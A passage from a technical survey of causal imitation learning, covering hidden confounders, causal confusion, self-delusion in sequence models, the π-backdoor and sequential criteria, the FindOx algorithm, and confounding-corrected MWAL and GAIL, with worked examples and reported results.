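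### Hidden knowledge, hidden noise and misleading cues

Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, classify hidden variables by whether the expert sees them. In their airline pricing example, the dataset omits seasonal demand and upcoming events, which the pricing experts know about. It also omits fluctuating operating costs, which affect the final price but are unknown to the experts when they set the profit margin. Researchers often discuss causal confusion alongside these two problems, although it can occur even when the recordings are complete.

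| Problem | Does the expert see the variable? | Do the recordings include it? | Clone trained on unlimited, varied data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-only knowledge, such as the horn | Yes | No | Can fall short of the expert |
| Noise in both state and action, such as operating costs | No | No | Learns a distorted version of the expert's rule |
| Causal confusion, such as a brake light | Yes | Yes | Matches the expert |

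A small calculation shows how much damage noise can do. Suppose a driver corrects half of any drift, so that when the car is a distance s to the right of center, the intended steering is −0.5s. A crosswind u lasts for a few seconds. It has already pushed the car sideways, so s = v + u, where v is drift from other causes. It is also pulling at the wheels, so the recorded steering is a = −0.5s + u. If u and v are independent normal variables with mean zero and the same variance, then on average half of any drift is due to the wind, and

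E[a | s] = −0.5s + E[u | s] = −0.5s + 0.5s = 0

A clone with unlimited data therefore learns to hold the wheel straight however far the car has drifted. The driver's rule uses only s, so the learner has all the information it needs to drive as well as the driver. But it can't separate the rule from the wind without further assumptions, for example about how quickly gusts die away.

Giving the clone the whole history of the episode doesn't necessarily solve this, because the noise also affects past states and actions. Shao and colleagues tested this in a simulated ticket market that had both kinds of hidden variable. With 20,000 recorded steps, behavior cloning earned about as much as a random policy, and a version that used the history did no better. Both also failed on three simulated robots with hidden target speeds and added noise. Shao and colleagues designed these environments to contain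 strong confounding, so we can't infer from the results how often confounding is this severe in practice.

### Causal confusion

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a network that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The network can predict braking very well from the light, so it may learn to brake only when the light is on and pay no attention to pedestrians. A network that can't see the dashboard drives better.

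The light is an attractive cue because it lets a learner predict the driver's braking almost perfectly. At ten steps a second, a ten-minute drive has 6,000 steps. If the driver brakes five times, the rule "do whatever you did in the last step" is wrong only at the ten steps where braking starts or stops, so it is right 99.8 percent of the time. Yet a car that follows this rule and starts with the brake off will never brake. The compounding-error bound of Ross and colleagues gives no useful guarantee here, because at an error rate of 1 in 600 it allows an extra loss of 60,000, when the largest possible loss is 6,000.

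De Haan and colleagues tested the effect on five tasks: a car climbing a hill, a simulated hopping robot, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the confounded version of each task, the learner's input included the expert's previous action, shown in the games as a small symbol on the screen. In the control version, random noise replaced the previous action, or the game image was left unaltered. All the clones had almost no error on held-out expert data. With more demonstrations, the control clones approached the expert's reward, while the confounded clones either needed many more demonstrations to do as well or never did. In Pong, the confounded clone predicted the expert's actions better than the control clone did but played worse.

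They also reprinted driving results from Wang and colleagues, who trained networks in the video game GTA V with and without the car's past positions as input. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

| Input | Perplexity on held-out data | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

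De Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence that causal confusion is common in realistic settings. The pattern fits that claim, but the results vary widely, and nobody checked which cue the network with history used.

Statistics from the recordings may not show which cue is false. In the hill-climbing task, the previous action shared 0.654 bits of information with the expert's next action, while the two variables the expert really used shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits. When de Haan and colleagues controlled for the previous state and action, all three figures fell below 0.03, because the past almost completely determines the present in this task. They instead trained one network with randomly masked inputs, tried it with different masks, and kept the mask that earned the most reward. This found the right inputs within tens of episodes on the hill-climbing and hopping-robot tasks, but it needs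 the total reward of each episode, which an apprentice doesn't normally have. In their other version, the expert provides labels instead of rewards, but this didn't work on the Atari games.

GAIL, Ho and Ermon's adversarial method, behaved differently. On the hopping robot, its training curves with and without the previous action did not differ significantly. This makes sense because a car that never brakes produces trajectories that look nothing like the expert's, so the discriminator can penalize it. But GAIL needed about 1,500 episodes and never did better than chance on the Atari games.

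### What later work found about causal confusion

De Haan and colleagues had added the misleading cue themselves. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studied more realistic tasks, in which the learner can work out the previous action from a series of observations and repeat it. Other researchers looked for remedies that don't require rewards or questions to the expert. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) varies the starting state to find which inputs to mask. On two simple control tasks, it did nearly as well as a clone with hand-picked inputs. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where people look, and improved an earlier method that hides random objects in the image.

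The problem persists, and *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) introduced a simulator and benchmark for it in driving. But some newer robot policies have the opposite fault. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) reports that recent diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise, often lose the dependence between successive actions, and that training them to predict past actions helps. Suppressing information about the past could therefore make such a policy worse.

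Inferring a reward doesn't reliably avoid this problem either. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) reports that researchers found causal confusion in rewards learned from people's preferences between trajectories on three robot tasks, even with many comparisons.

Researchers also disagree about what to call the problem. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) treats causal confusion, copycat behavior and "feedback-driven covariate shift" as variations of one problem. The third term emphasizes that the learner's own actions change its inputs. Guo, Dong and colleagues conclude in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) that the problem remains a hazard whatever it is called, because each case has needed its own fix or burdensome questions to the expert.

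Guo and colleagues add a case in which a large robot model proposes an action, a human operator sometimes takes over, and a small network learns the difference between the operator's action and the proposal. If the small network also receives the proposal as an input, it can cancel the proposal exactly. It then has to learn the operator's whole action from scratch, and the large model contributes nothing. Guo and colleagues proved that this version has the same solutions as behavior cloning for any dataset, so more data won't remove the shortcut. More data can reduce the harm, though, because with enough takeovers a clone of the operator could be a good policy. Their fix is to withhold the proposal from the small network.

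### Treating one's own actions as evidence

Some hidden variables, such as how slippery the road is or what a customer wants, stay the same for a whole episode, so a learner could work them out as it goes along. A sequence model, which predicts each item from everything that came before, seems well suited to this, but Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) showed in *Shaking the foundations* that such a model can draw wrong conclusions about them from its own actions.

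One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens that one. A model trained on recordings of this expert learns that the opened box always contains the prize. When the model chooses for itself, it picks a box at random and then assigns probability 1 to finding the prize there, although the true probability is one half. The same two probabilities appear in the horn example, also because only the expert's choice depends on the hidden variable.

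Let θ be the hidden context, a the action and o the result. After watching an expert, the correct belief about θ is

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)

The factor P(a | θ) is there because the expert's choice is a clue to what the expert knows. The model's own choice is no such clue, so the factor should drop out:

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

Ortega and colleagues demonstrated the difference with five slot machines. One pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The expert plays the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose the model tries machine 3 and wins nothing. The probability it assigns to machine 3 being best should fall from 1/5 to 1/13. If it counts its own choice as evidence, the probability rises to 1/3.

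Playing longer can make this worse. Each play of a bad machine multiplies the odds in its favor over the best machine by 6, because an expert would be six times as likely to choose it if it were the best. The poor results typically divide those odds by only about 1.7. In two of three twenty-round runs, the model that counted its own choices as evidence settled mainly on a wrong machine. The corrected model was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three. These runs are only an illustration, but given these odds, the effect isn't a matter of luck.

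More demonstrations don't correct the error. Once the model picks a different action from the expert's, the rest of that recorded episode can't be used for training, and another recording that begins with the model's action may come from a different hidden context. Ortega and colleagues note that this would be true even if the dataset contained every possible sequence. An expert can provide the missing data by labeling the model's own trajectories, but in 2021 Ortega and colleagues considered learning from recordings alone an open problem. They expect the error to be small when the observations are very informative about the context.

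Shao and colleagues group this problem with the cases of noise, but it fits better with the horn example, because the expert in these examples knows the hidden context.

### Do current language models have this problem?

A language model learns from text whose writers knew things the text doesn't mention, and it then treats its own output as part of the text to continue. Ortega and colleagues imagine a restaurant assistant that keeps offering cheeseburgers after the customer has corrected it twice. Several experiments have since found that models put too much weight on their own earlier output:

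- *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models make more mistakes after seeing their own mistakes. Planting more errors in the history lowered later accuracy further, and larger models were still susceptible.
- Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, tested 11 models on 8 reasoning tasks. Leaving failed attempts in the context lowered performance by 10 to 20 percent, and outside feedback didn't eliminate the effect.
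- *Pigeonholing* (2026) compared accuracy on the same problems with and without earlier mistakes in the conversation. The rank correlation was 0.13 for GPT-4.1, so doing well on a problem normally said little about doing well after mistakes. It was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.
- *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) inserted a sentence into an agent's reasoning that called its second-choice move correct. The agent switched to that move every time if it had given its original choice a probability below 0.7, and 62.5 percent of the time if the probability was at least 0.95.

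This is what we would expect if models took their own output as evidence, but it doesn't establish Ortega and colleagues' explanation. The tests mostly used reasoning problems and planted errors, with no context that a demonstrator knew and the model didn't. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* suggests another possible cause: models learn from what is in their context, including past mistakes, which they treat as examples to follow. *LMAct* (2024), a benchmark in which models imitate demonstrations in their prompts, discusses self-delusion only as a theoretical problem for tasks with hidden information.

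Models also differ in how well they recover from errors. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that planting errors in models' reasoning lowered success rates by an average of 78.1 percent for models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and 41.7 percent for larger ones. Only R1, a model trained to reason at length, largely recovered.

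## When is it safe to copy the expert, and which observations should the learner ignore?

No policy could match the driver in the horn example, but in many other confounded problems, a learner can match the expert by imitating it using only some of the available observations. Choosing them is hard, because including an extra observation can do as much harm as leaving out a needed one.

Suppose U₁ and U₂ are fair coins that the recordings omit. The expert plays X = U₁. The recordings include X and a variable Z, which is 1 only when both coins are 1. The reward Y is 1 when X differs from U₂.

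| U₁ | U₂ | Z | Expert's X | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The expert earns 1/2 on average. A clone that uses Z always plays 1 when Z is 1, as the expert did, and earns nothing in those cases. When Z is 0, the clone plays 1 a third of the time, as the expert did. U₂ is also 1 in a third of these cases, but the clone chooses independently of U₂, so the two differ with probability 1/3 × 2/3 + 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/9. Z is 0 three quarters of the time, so the clone earns 3/4 × 4/9 = 1/3 on average. A learner that ignores Z and plays 1 half the time, matching the expert's overall frequency, earns 1/2.

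When Z is 0, the expert's action X and U₂ can't both be 1, so they tend to differ, and the expert earns 2/3. The clone copies the frequencies of the expert's actions but loses this connection to U₂. Z is a collider, like the passenger's phone call in the earlier highway example, so sorting the recordings by Z creates an association between X and U₂ that the learner can't reproduce. If the recordings aren't sorted by Z, neither the expert's action nor the learner's is related to U₂.

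Cloning on Z could also have helped. If Y were 1 when X equals U₂, the expert would still earn 1/2, but the clone would earn 2/3. The recordings contain no rewards, so the learner can't tell which case it is in. If it knew the original mechanism, it could earn 3/4 by playing 0 when Z is 1 and 1 when Z is 0. Ignoring Z guarantees the expert's reward, but using Z can sometimes earn more.

### Matching a reward nobody recorded

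Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, worked out when a learner can match the expert on a single decision. Their learner has the distribution P(o) of the recorded variables, the causal diagram, and a policy scope, which lists the observations its action X may depend on. It doesn't have the reward Y or the functions that generate the variables. The problem is imitable if there is a way to compute from P(o) a policy π within the scope such that

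P(y | do(π)) = P(y)

in every structural causal model that fits the diagram, whatever recordings that model produces. This asks for the whole distribution of the reward to match, so the expected reward matches too.

When the reward is not recorded, the value of a policy is never identifiable, because the same recordings fit any number of reward functions. The expert may still be imitable, meaning that the learner can match the expert's value without knowing what it is. For example, if the action X affects W, W affects the reward Y, and there are no hidden common causes, the learner only needs to take each action as often as the expert does overall.

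The reverse can also happen. If we add a hidden coin U that affects both X and Y, and the recordings now include Y, a standard formula, given below, yields the reward of every policy. But if X = U, W = X, and Y is 1 when W equals U, the expert always earns 1, while every policy available to the learner earns 1/2 on average. The learner can compute this average exactly but can't improve on it.

### The π-backdoor condition

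The test for whether a problem is imitable starts by deleting every arrow that leaves X, which leaves only the backdoor paths to Y. A set C of observations within the policy scope satisfies the π-backdoor condition if conditioning on C blocks all of these paths. (The π is part of the name and doesn't refer to a particular policy.) Zhang and colleagues proved that the problem is imitable exactly when such a set exists, and that the learner can then use the policy π(x | c) = P(x | c), which is ordinary behavior cloning with a restricted list of inputs.

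One direction of the proof takes a line. If C blocks the backdoor paths, the average outcome for a given x and c doesn't depend on who chose x, so

P(y) = Σₓ,𝒸 P(c) P(x | c) P(y | do(x), c) = P(y | do(π))

The horn example failed at this step.

For the other direction, Zhang and colleagues constructed a model that defeats every policy. If no adjustment set exists, the diagram can be reduced to one containing a chain

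X ↔ Z₁ ↔ … ↔ Zₙ ↔ Y

in which every Zᵢ is an observation that affects the reward. Let each hidden common cause be a fair coin, and let each variable be 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. Every coin then reaches Y by exactly two routes and cancels itself out, so Y is always 0 when the expert acts. The learner's action no longer carries the first coin, which breaks the cancellation. Whatever the learner observes, the coin nearest to Y still looks like a fair coin, so Y is 0 only half the time. The horn example is this construction with a single Z and the labels on the reward swapped.

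The learner needs to check only one of the exponentially many candidate sets. A lemma in *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash, 2023) states that if any set works, so does the set of all permitted observations that affect the action or the reward, directly or through other variables. In the coin example, Z affects neither, so the set excludes it. The horn example's diagram differs only in having an arrow from Z to Y. There, Z affects the reward, and a backdoor path stays open with or without Z in the set.

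The condition also identifies cases where a missing variable does no harm. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) describes a driver who reacts to a horn that the recordings omit. Whether the horn sounds depends only on the cars in front, behind and to the side, and the horn affects the outcome only through the driver. A learner whose cameras cover all three directions can infer whether the horn sounded, and cloning the driver's behavior from those views succeeds. For the case where the side camera is missing, the paper gives a model in which every policy available to the learner earns 1/2 while the driver earns 1.

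The π-backdoor condition is complete, meaning that it correctly determines whether any single-decision diagram is imitable under any policy scope. But "not imitable" means only that the learner fails to match the expert in at least one model with that diagram. The learner may still succeed in the model that generated the recordings.

### Using the recorded frequencies

To take advantage of a more forgiving model, Zhang and colleagues also use the numbers in P(o). They then require a match only in the models that both fit the diagram and produce those numbers, a weaker condition that they call practical imitability. To meet it, they look for a surrogate, a recorded variable S through which the action has all of its effect on the reward. Any policy that gives S the same distribution as the expert did will also match the reward:

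P(y | do(π)) = Σₛ P(y | s) P(s | do(π))

The learner can check this only if P(s | do(π)) is identifiable. Suppose X affects W, W affects S, S affects Y, and a hidden U affects both X and S. The π-backdoor condition fails, because the only recorded variable that could block X ← U → S → Y is S, which comes after the action and so can't be an input to the policy. However, U doesn't confound the effect of X on W, and adjusting for X takes care of the confounding between W and S. Putting the two links together gives the front-door formula:

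P(s | do(x)) = Σ_w P(w | x) Σₓ′ P(s | x′, w) P(x′)

One of their test models has this diagram. U is 1 with probability 0.9, the expert's X agrees with U 90 percent of the time, and W agrees with X 90 percent of the time. S is normally 1 when W differs from U and 0 when they match, but with probability 0.1 its value is flipped. The reward is 1 when S is 0. The expert earns an average reward of 0.756. A clone plays X = 1 with the expert's frequency, 0.82, and earns about 0.664.

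The front-door formula gives P(S = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.244 and P(S = 1 | do(X = 0)) = 0.756, while the recordings have P(S = 1) = 0.244. To match the recordings, the learner should play X = 1 with probability

(0.244 − 0.756) / (0.244 − 0.756) = 1

A learner that always plays 1 therefore earns 0.756, just like the expert, even though it never copies the expert's other action.

This works only if the answer lies between 0 and 1, meaning the expert's result falls between the results of the two fixed actions. About half of 100,000 random binary models with this diagram met that requirement. The distance between the learner's and the expert's reward distributions, measured as the sum of absolute differences in probability, averaged 0.0016 for this method and 0.0147 for cloning.

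Zhang and colleagues' general algorithm, IMITATE, searches for a surrogate together with a policy scope in which the policy's effect on that surrogate is identifiable. This scope may have to be narrower than the original one, because letting the policy respond to a collider can make an otherwise computable effect impossible to compute. They proved that any policy the algorithm returns matches the expert, but they didn't prove that the algorithm finds every such policy.

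When W is something like an image, summing over its values isn't practical. The learner instead trains one neural network per variable, connected as in the diagram, until the networks together reproduce the recorded distribution. It then tries out policies in the resulting model. The model's functions may be quite different from the real ones, but an identifiable quantity has the same value in every model that fits both the diagram and the recordings.

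To test this, Zhang and colleagues replaced W in the model above with 784-pixel pictures of handwritten zeros and ones. The distance between reward distributions was 0.0634 for their method and 0.1900 for cloning. They discarded three of the 16 runs because the image networks' training had collapsed. In smaller tests without images, using 100 random models for each diagram, the same approach's reward differed from the expert's by an average of 0.003 when a solution existed and 0.0206 when none did.

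Their highway test compares two sets of inputs for a learner that sets a car's speed. The first contains only the speed of the car in front, and the second adds whether a car to the left is braking. Weather, which is hidden, affects both that braking and the reward. The distance between the learner's and the expert's reward distributions was 0.0018 when the learner used only the front car's speed and 0.2937 when it also used the braking.

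The speeds in this test are real, from drone recordings of German highways, but the rest of the model is artificial. Zhang and colleagues searched automatically for the mechanism that made the extra input most harmful. They found the coin example, except that each coin came up 1 about 62 percent of the time. With those coins, the learner's reward is 0.472 if it ignores Z and 0.292 if it uses Z. The test proves that one harmless-looking input can reduce the reward by over a third, but it isn't evidence about how often this happens on highways.

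### Why checking each action separately fails

A driver makes many decisions on a trip, and the inputs chosen for one decision can make another unsafe to copy. In 1995, Pearl and Robins extended the backdoor criterion to sequences of actions to compute a plan's effect when the outcome is recorded. Kumor and colleagues later showed that this extension doesn't guarantee successful imitation.

In the counterexample, U₁ and U₂ are again hidden fair coins, and the expert acts twice. The first action is X₁ = U₁. The recordings then show Z, which is 1 when the coins differ and 0 otherwise, and the second action is X₂ = Z. The reward is 1 when X₁ + X₂ + U₂ is even and 0 otherwise. The expert always earns 1 because each coin contributes twice to the parity of this sum. A learner chooses X₁ without knowing U₁, and Z then gives it no information about U₂, so it earns 1/2 on average whatever it does.

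The 1995 criterion nevertheless accepts a policy that uses no inputs for X₁ and Z for X₂. When it checks X₁, it deletes the arrows into X₂, as if X₂ were fixed in advance. But a learner that copies the expert chooses X₂ based on Z, which creates the path X₁ ← U₁ → Z → X₂ → Y. The check on X₁ therefore has to account for how the learner will choose X₂.

### The sequential π-backdoor criterion

Kumor and colleagues build this into the diagram. For each action Xᵢ, choose a set Cᵢ of observations that come before it. The manipulated graph G′ᵢ is the original diagram with two changes: delete every arrow into the actions after Xᵢ, and draw new arrows into each of those actions from its chosen inputs. In this graph, the learner has already taken over all the later actions. The sets satisfy the sequential π-backdoor criterion if each action Xᵢ meets at least one of these conditions:

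- After deleting the arrows out of Xᵢ in G′ᵢ, conditioning on Cᵢ blocks every path between Xᵢ and Y.
- Xᵢ has no effect on Y in G′ᵢ, meaning that no chain of forward arrows leads from it to Y.

If the criterion holds, the learner can match the expert by copying P(xᵢ | cᵢ) for every action. The proof works backward from the last action. By the single-decision result, the reward distribution stays the same when the learner's copied policy chooses that action instead of the expert. The same argument then applies to the previous action, with the expert replaced by a combined policy in which the expert makes the earlier decisions and the learner makes the last one. Changing a later action doesn't affect what came before it, so the original recordings still give the right probabilities at each stage.

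The second condition makes it possible to recover from a bad guess. Suppose a driver hears on the radio, which the recordings omit, that there is a jam ahead, and enters a detour into the navigation system (X₁). The screen then shows an exit arrow (W), and the driver follows it off the highway (X₂). Before the exit, the queue comes into view (Z). The trip goes well if the driver leaves the highway when there is a jam and stays on it when there isn't. If U is the hidden jam, the diagram is

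X₁ → W → X₂ → Y,  X₁ ← U → Z → Y

The learner can't hear the radio, so it has to guess what to enter in the navigation system. If it learns to base the exit decision on the screen, as the driver did, it follows its own guess, which is right half the time if jams are as common as clear roads. But in the recordings, drivers exit exactly when there is a queue, so a learner that bases the decision on the queue alone is always right, whatever it entered earlier.

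The first action fails when checked separately, because the path X₁ ← U → Z → Y is open and the queue isn't visible in time to block it. In G′₁, where the queue is the only input to X₂, the first action no longer leads to Y, so it meets the second condition. Giving the learner more inputs for X₂ would undo this. The screen predicts the driver's decision best, so a clone that had both the screen and the queue would tend to rely on the screen.

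### FindOx, traced on the navigation example

Each action can have exponentially many candidate sets of inputs, and the choices interact, so trying every combination isn't feasible. Kumor and colleagues found an algorithm, FindOx, that runs in polynomial time. It chooses the inputs to later actions to cut off as many earlier variables as possible from the reward.

FindOx builds up a set Oˣ of actions and variables that lead to them. It considers only variables that affect Y, starts with the latest, and applies the following rules:

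1. If everything that a variable directly affects is already in Oˣ, the variable is a candidate. Find the earliest action to which FindOx has assigned any of those effects.
2. Otherwise, the variable is a candidate only if it is itself an action. Use that action.
3. List the other variables connected to the candidate through chains of hidden common causes, leaving out any that are already in Oˣ.
4. Add the candidate to Oˣ, and assign it to the action from rule 1 or 2, if the listed variables that come before that action separate it from the rest of the list.
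5. Go through the variables again until a full pass adds nothing.

In the navigation example, the order is X₁, Z, W, X₂, Y. The last column of the table gives the inputs X₂ would use if the search stopped there.

| Variable | What FindOx does | Inputs to X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| X₂ (exit) | Adds it, since it is an action with no hidden common causes | W |
| W (screen) | Adds it, since it affects only X₂ and has no hidden common causes | X₁ |
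| Z (queue) | Skips it, since it affects the reward directly and isn't an action | X₁ |
| X₁ (navigation) | Adds it, since it affects only W and its hidden link is to Z, which comes before X₂ | Z |

A second pass adds nothing. The problem is imitable because both actions are in Oˣ. If the queue became visible only after the exit, X₁ would fail the check and would not be in Oˣ, so the problem would not be imitable.

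The inputs come from the Markov boundary of Oˣ, the smallest set of outside variables that makes Oˣ independent of everything else outside it. This boundary is computed after deleting the arrows out of the actions, and here it contains only Z. The inputs can also include boundary actions, which are actions that directly affect something outside Oˣ. In this example, X₂ is the only one. Each action takes as inputs the variables in the Markov boundary and the boundary actions that come before it. X₁ therefore has no inputs and X₂ uses Z, as in the solution above.

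### What completeness covers

Kumor and colleagues proved that if no sets satisfy the sequential criterion, the problem isn't imitable. One of their examples shows why a later observation can't always make up for a wrong early guess. A hidden coin decides the expert's first action, which picks one of two other hidden coins. The learner later sees which coin the expert would have picked and how it landed. The expert's second action copies that result, and the reward is 1 if the second action matches the coin picked by the first. The learner picks the wrong coin half the time. It then discovers the mistake but never sees how its own coin landed, so its average reward is at most 3/4.

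The proof assumes that each action may depend on everything recorded before it, a restriction that Bareinboim and colleagues state explicitly when they restate the theorem. A learner with a shorter memory can still rely on the criterion when it holds, but the theorem doesn't establish that imitation is impossible for that learner when the criterion fails. The single-decision theorem has no such restriction. The sequential criterion also doesn't use the recorded frequencies, so a surrogate might still provide a solution when the criterion fails.

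Bareinboim and colleagues also give a diagram on which the 1995 criterion and the imitation criterion each accept a choice of inputs that the other rejects. A designer therefore can't use standard software for computing the effects of plans as a conservative substitute for the imitation criterion. In later work, Ruan and colleagues use a minimal version of the imitation criterion for inverse reinforcement learning, and a sliding-window approximation makes the criterion usable on long tasks.

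### How much do the right inputs matter?

Kumor and colleagues compared four ways of choosing inputs on four two-action diagrams, with 10,000 random models of each. The table gives the average absolute gap between the expert's and the learner's expected reward, in percentage points.

| Diagram | Sequential criterion | Each action checked separately | The expert's recorded inputs | Everything recorded so far |
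|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a misleading observation | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Needs an observation the expert didn't use | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Same, but it arrives after the first action | 0.04 | Not imitable | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Two-coin counterexample | Not imitable | Not imitable | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Gaps of 0.04 or 0.05 are sampling error. Only the sequential criterion gives the right answer in every row. Of the two usual rules of thumb, using every observation fails in the first row, and using the observations the expert used fails in the second.

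However, the gaps are tiny, averaging about a quarter of a percentage point even for the worst choice, although the results varied a lot between models. Zhang and colleagues' random models also showed small losses from cloning. The large losses in both papers come from models that the researchers designed to produce them. In a second test, for example, Kumor and colleagues altered highway data to fit an adversarial model, and only the inputs chosen by the sequential criterion came close to the expert's reward. Real demonstrations could resemble either kind of model. The averages in the table may understate the risk, because effects in random models tend to be weak and partly cancel out, whereas a real driver might react strongly to a horn.

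### When an arrow is only sometimes there

The diagrams so far treat each influence as either possible or absent. Jamshidi and colleagues also consider influences that disappear in certain circumstances, a property called context-specific independence. In their example, a driver's speed depends on a speed limit that is missing from the recordings. In heavy traffic, the driver can't go fast enough for the limit to matter. The arrow from the speed limit to the driver's action is therefore labeled as absent when traffic is heavy.

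This can make a problem imitable that otherwise wouldn't be. Suppose that in heavy traffic the limit doesn't affect the driver's speed, while in light traffic it affects the speed but has no separate effect on the reward. An ordinary diagram must include both arrows, X ← limit → Y, and so fails the π-backdoor condition. But the two arrows are never active at the same time, so a learner that clones the driver's speed separately for heavy and light traffic matches the driver in both.

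If the limit affected both the driver and the reward in light traffic, the learner could be sure of matching the driver only in heavy traffic. Jamshidi and colleagues proved that the problem as a whole is imitable only if it is imitable in every context. Imitability in every context is also sufficient if the context variables are influenced only by each other. In that case, their algorithm checks the contexts one at a time and combines the resulting policies.

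Ordinary single-decision diagrams need only one check, but the number of contexts can grow exponentially. Jamshidi and colleagues proved that deciding imitability with such labels is NP-hard, so an efficient method for all cases is unlikely. Still, in random diagrams with up to hundreds of variables, adding labels that depended on just three context variables noticeably increased the share of imitable problems.

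Labels can also reveal the effect of an action on a surrogate. In another example from Jamshidi and colleagues, a company sets prices according to demand, which isn't recorded, and sales are a surrogate for profit. During a recession the company stops adjusting prices to demand, so the recession records show the unconfounded effect of price on sales. The learner can then look for a pricing policy that reproduces the overall distribution of sales. Their formula also applies the recession figures to good times, which is correct only if a recession affects sales through prices alone. That seems doubtful for a real company, although the method doesn't depend on this example.

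In a test on a synthetic model with no adjustment set and no surrogate that works in all contexts, the expert's average reward was 1.367 and the learner's was 1.358. A simple clone that copied the overall action frequencies got 1.194, and one that also used an observed cause of the action got 1.193. The learner had the correct labels in this test. Only some context-specific independences can be learned from recordings. For the rest, the designer has to know when the expert ignores something the learner can't see.

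## How are feature matching and multiplicative weights repaired for confounded data?

A learner that copies the expert using the right inputs gets the same reward as the expert, even if the expert is bad. MWAL, the multiplicative-weights algorithm of Syed and Schapire, can do better than a bad expert, but it has to predict the results of policies the expert never used, and confounding makes those predictions wrong. Ruan and colleagues, whose horn example showed inverse reinforcement learning failing on confounded data, also found a way to correct the predictions. With these corrections, the learner can run MWAL or GAIL almost unchanged.

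### A game against the causal model

In Syed and Schapire's game, the adversary picks a reward. Here the adversary picks an entire structural causal model from the set 𝓜 of models that fit the causal diagram and would produce the recorded distribution P(O). Picking a model also fixes how the unrecorded reward Y depends on everything else. The learner picks a policy from a policy scope S, which lists the inputs each action may use, and tries to achieve

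v* = max over π in S of min over M in 𝓜 of ( E_M[Y | do(π)] − E_M[Y] )

If v* is 0, some policy does at least as well as the expert in every model that fits the data. If v* is positive, some policy beats the expert in all of those models. Ruan and colleagues subtract the learner's reward from the expert's, so their game values have the opposite sign.

Nobody can search through every such model, because the functions and hidden variables could be almost anything. The search becomes manageable if the value of every policy in the scope has the form

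E[Y | do(π)] = Σ E[Y | x\*, z\*] ρ_π(x\*, z\*)

Here x\* stands for the actions that still affect the reward once the learner is in control, and z\* for the inputs to those actions. In the navigation example from the previous section, x\* is the exit decision and z\* is the queue, because what the learner typed into the navigation system no longer matters. The corrected occupancy measure ρ_π depends only on the policy and the recorded distribution, so the learner can compute it without observing any rewards.

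All that remains unknown is the average reward for each combination of x\* and z\*. Call it r(x\*, z\*), and let R be the set of such functions that the designer considers possible. The game is then

v* = max over π in S of min over r in R of Σ r(x\*, z\*) ( ρ_π(x\*, z\*) − P(x\*, z\*) )

The projection algorithm, MWAL and GAIL all solve this game, with recorded frequencies for the expert and a corrected measure for the learner.

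The first condition under which this works is a stricter form of the sequential π-backdoor criterion of Kumor and colleagues. The inputs have to satisfy the criterion and also be minimal, so that removing any of them would violate it. A designer can get a minimal scope by starting from any scope that satisfies the criterion and deleting inputs until no more can go. Ruan and colleagues proved that the corrected measure is then

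ρ_π(x\*, z\*) = Πᵢ P(zᵢ | earlier x\* and z\*) πᵢ(xᵢ | zᵢ)

For each action in turn, this multiplies the probability that its inputs take the values zᵢ by the probability that the learner then chooses xᵢ. The proof replaces the expert's choices with the learner's one action at a time. For each replacement, it multiplies the recorded probabilities by the learner's probability of the action and divides by the expert's. This step is valid only if the action is unconfounded given its own inputs and all the earlier actions and inputs.

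### Inputs that are safe to copy but not to plan with

An unneeded input can do harm even when a clone could use it safely. In Ruan and colleagues' example, a learner sees Z₁, takes action X₁, sees Z₂ and takes action X₂. Both actions affect the reward, and Z₂ affects X₂ and the reward. Hidden common causes form the chain

X₂ ↔ Z₂ ↔ Z₁ ↔ Y

If X₁ takes Z₁ as input and X₂ takes Z₂, the sequential criterion is satisfied, so a clone with these inputs matches the expert. But the expert's first action, X₁, is random, so it has no backdoor path to block and Z₁ is unnecessary. In the minimal scope, X₁ has no inputs and X₂ uses only Z₂.

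Cloning only requires the copied policy to have the right value, but the game compares many policies, so the learner needs a correct value for each. If X₁ responds to Z₁, the formula has to average over Z₁, and E[Y | x₁, x₂, z₁, z₂] conditions on both Z₁ and Z₂. Because both are colliders on the chain, conditioning on them makes the expert's second action informative about the hidden cause of the reward, but the learner's second action has no such connection.

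The paper's first test model shows how large the error can be. Four hidden coins, A, B, C and D, come up 1 with probabilities 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. Z₁ is 1 when A and C differ, and Z₂ is 1 when an odd number of A, B and D are 1. The expert randomly sets X₁ to 1 with probability 0.68, and its X₂ is 1 when A and D differ. The reward is 1 when an odd number of C, X₁ and X₂ are 1. The expert earns 0.45 on average.

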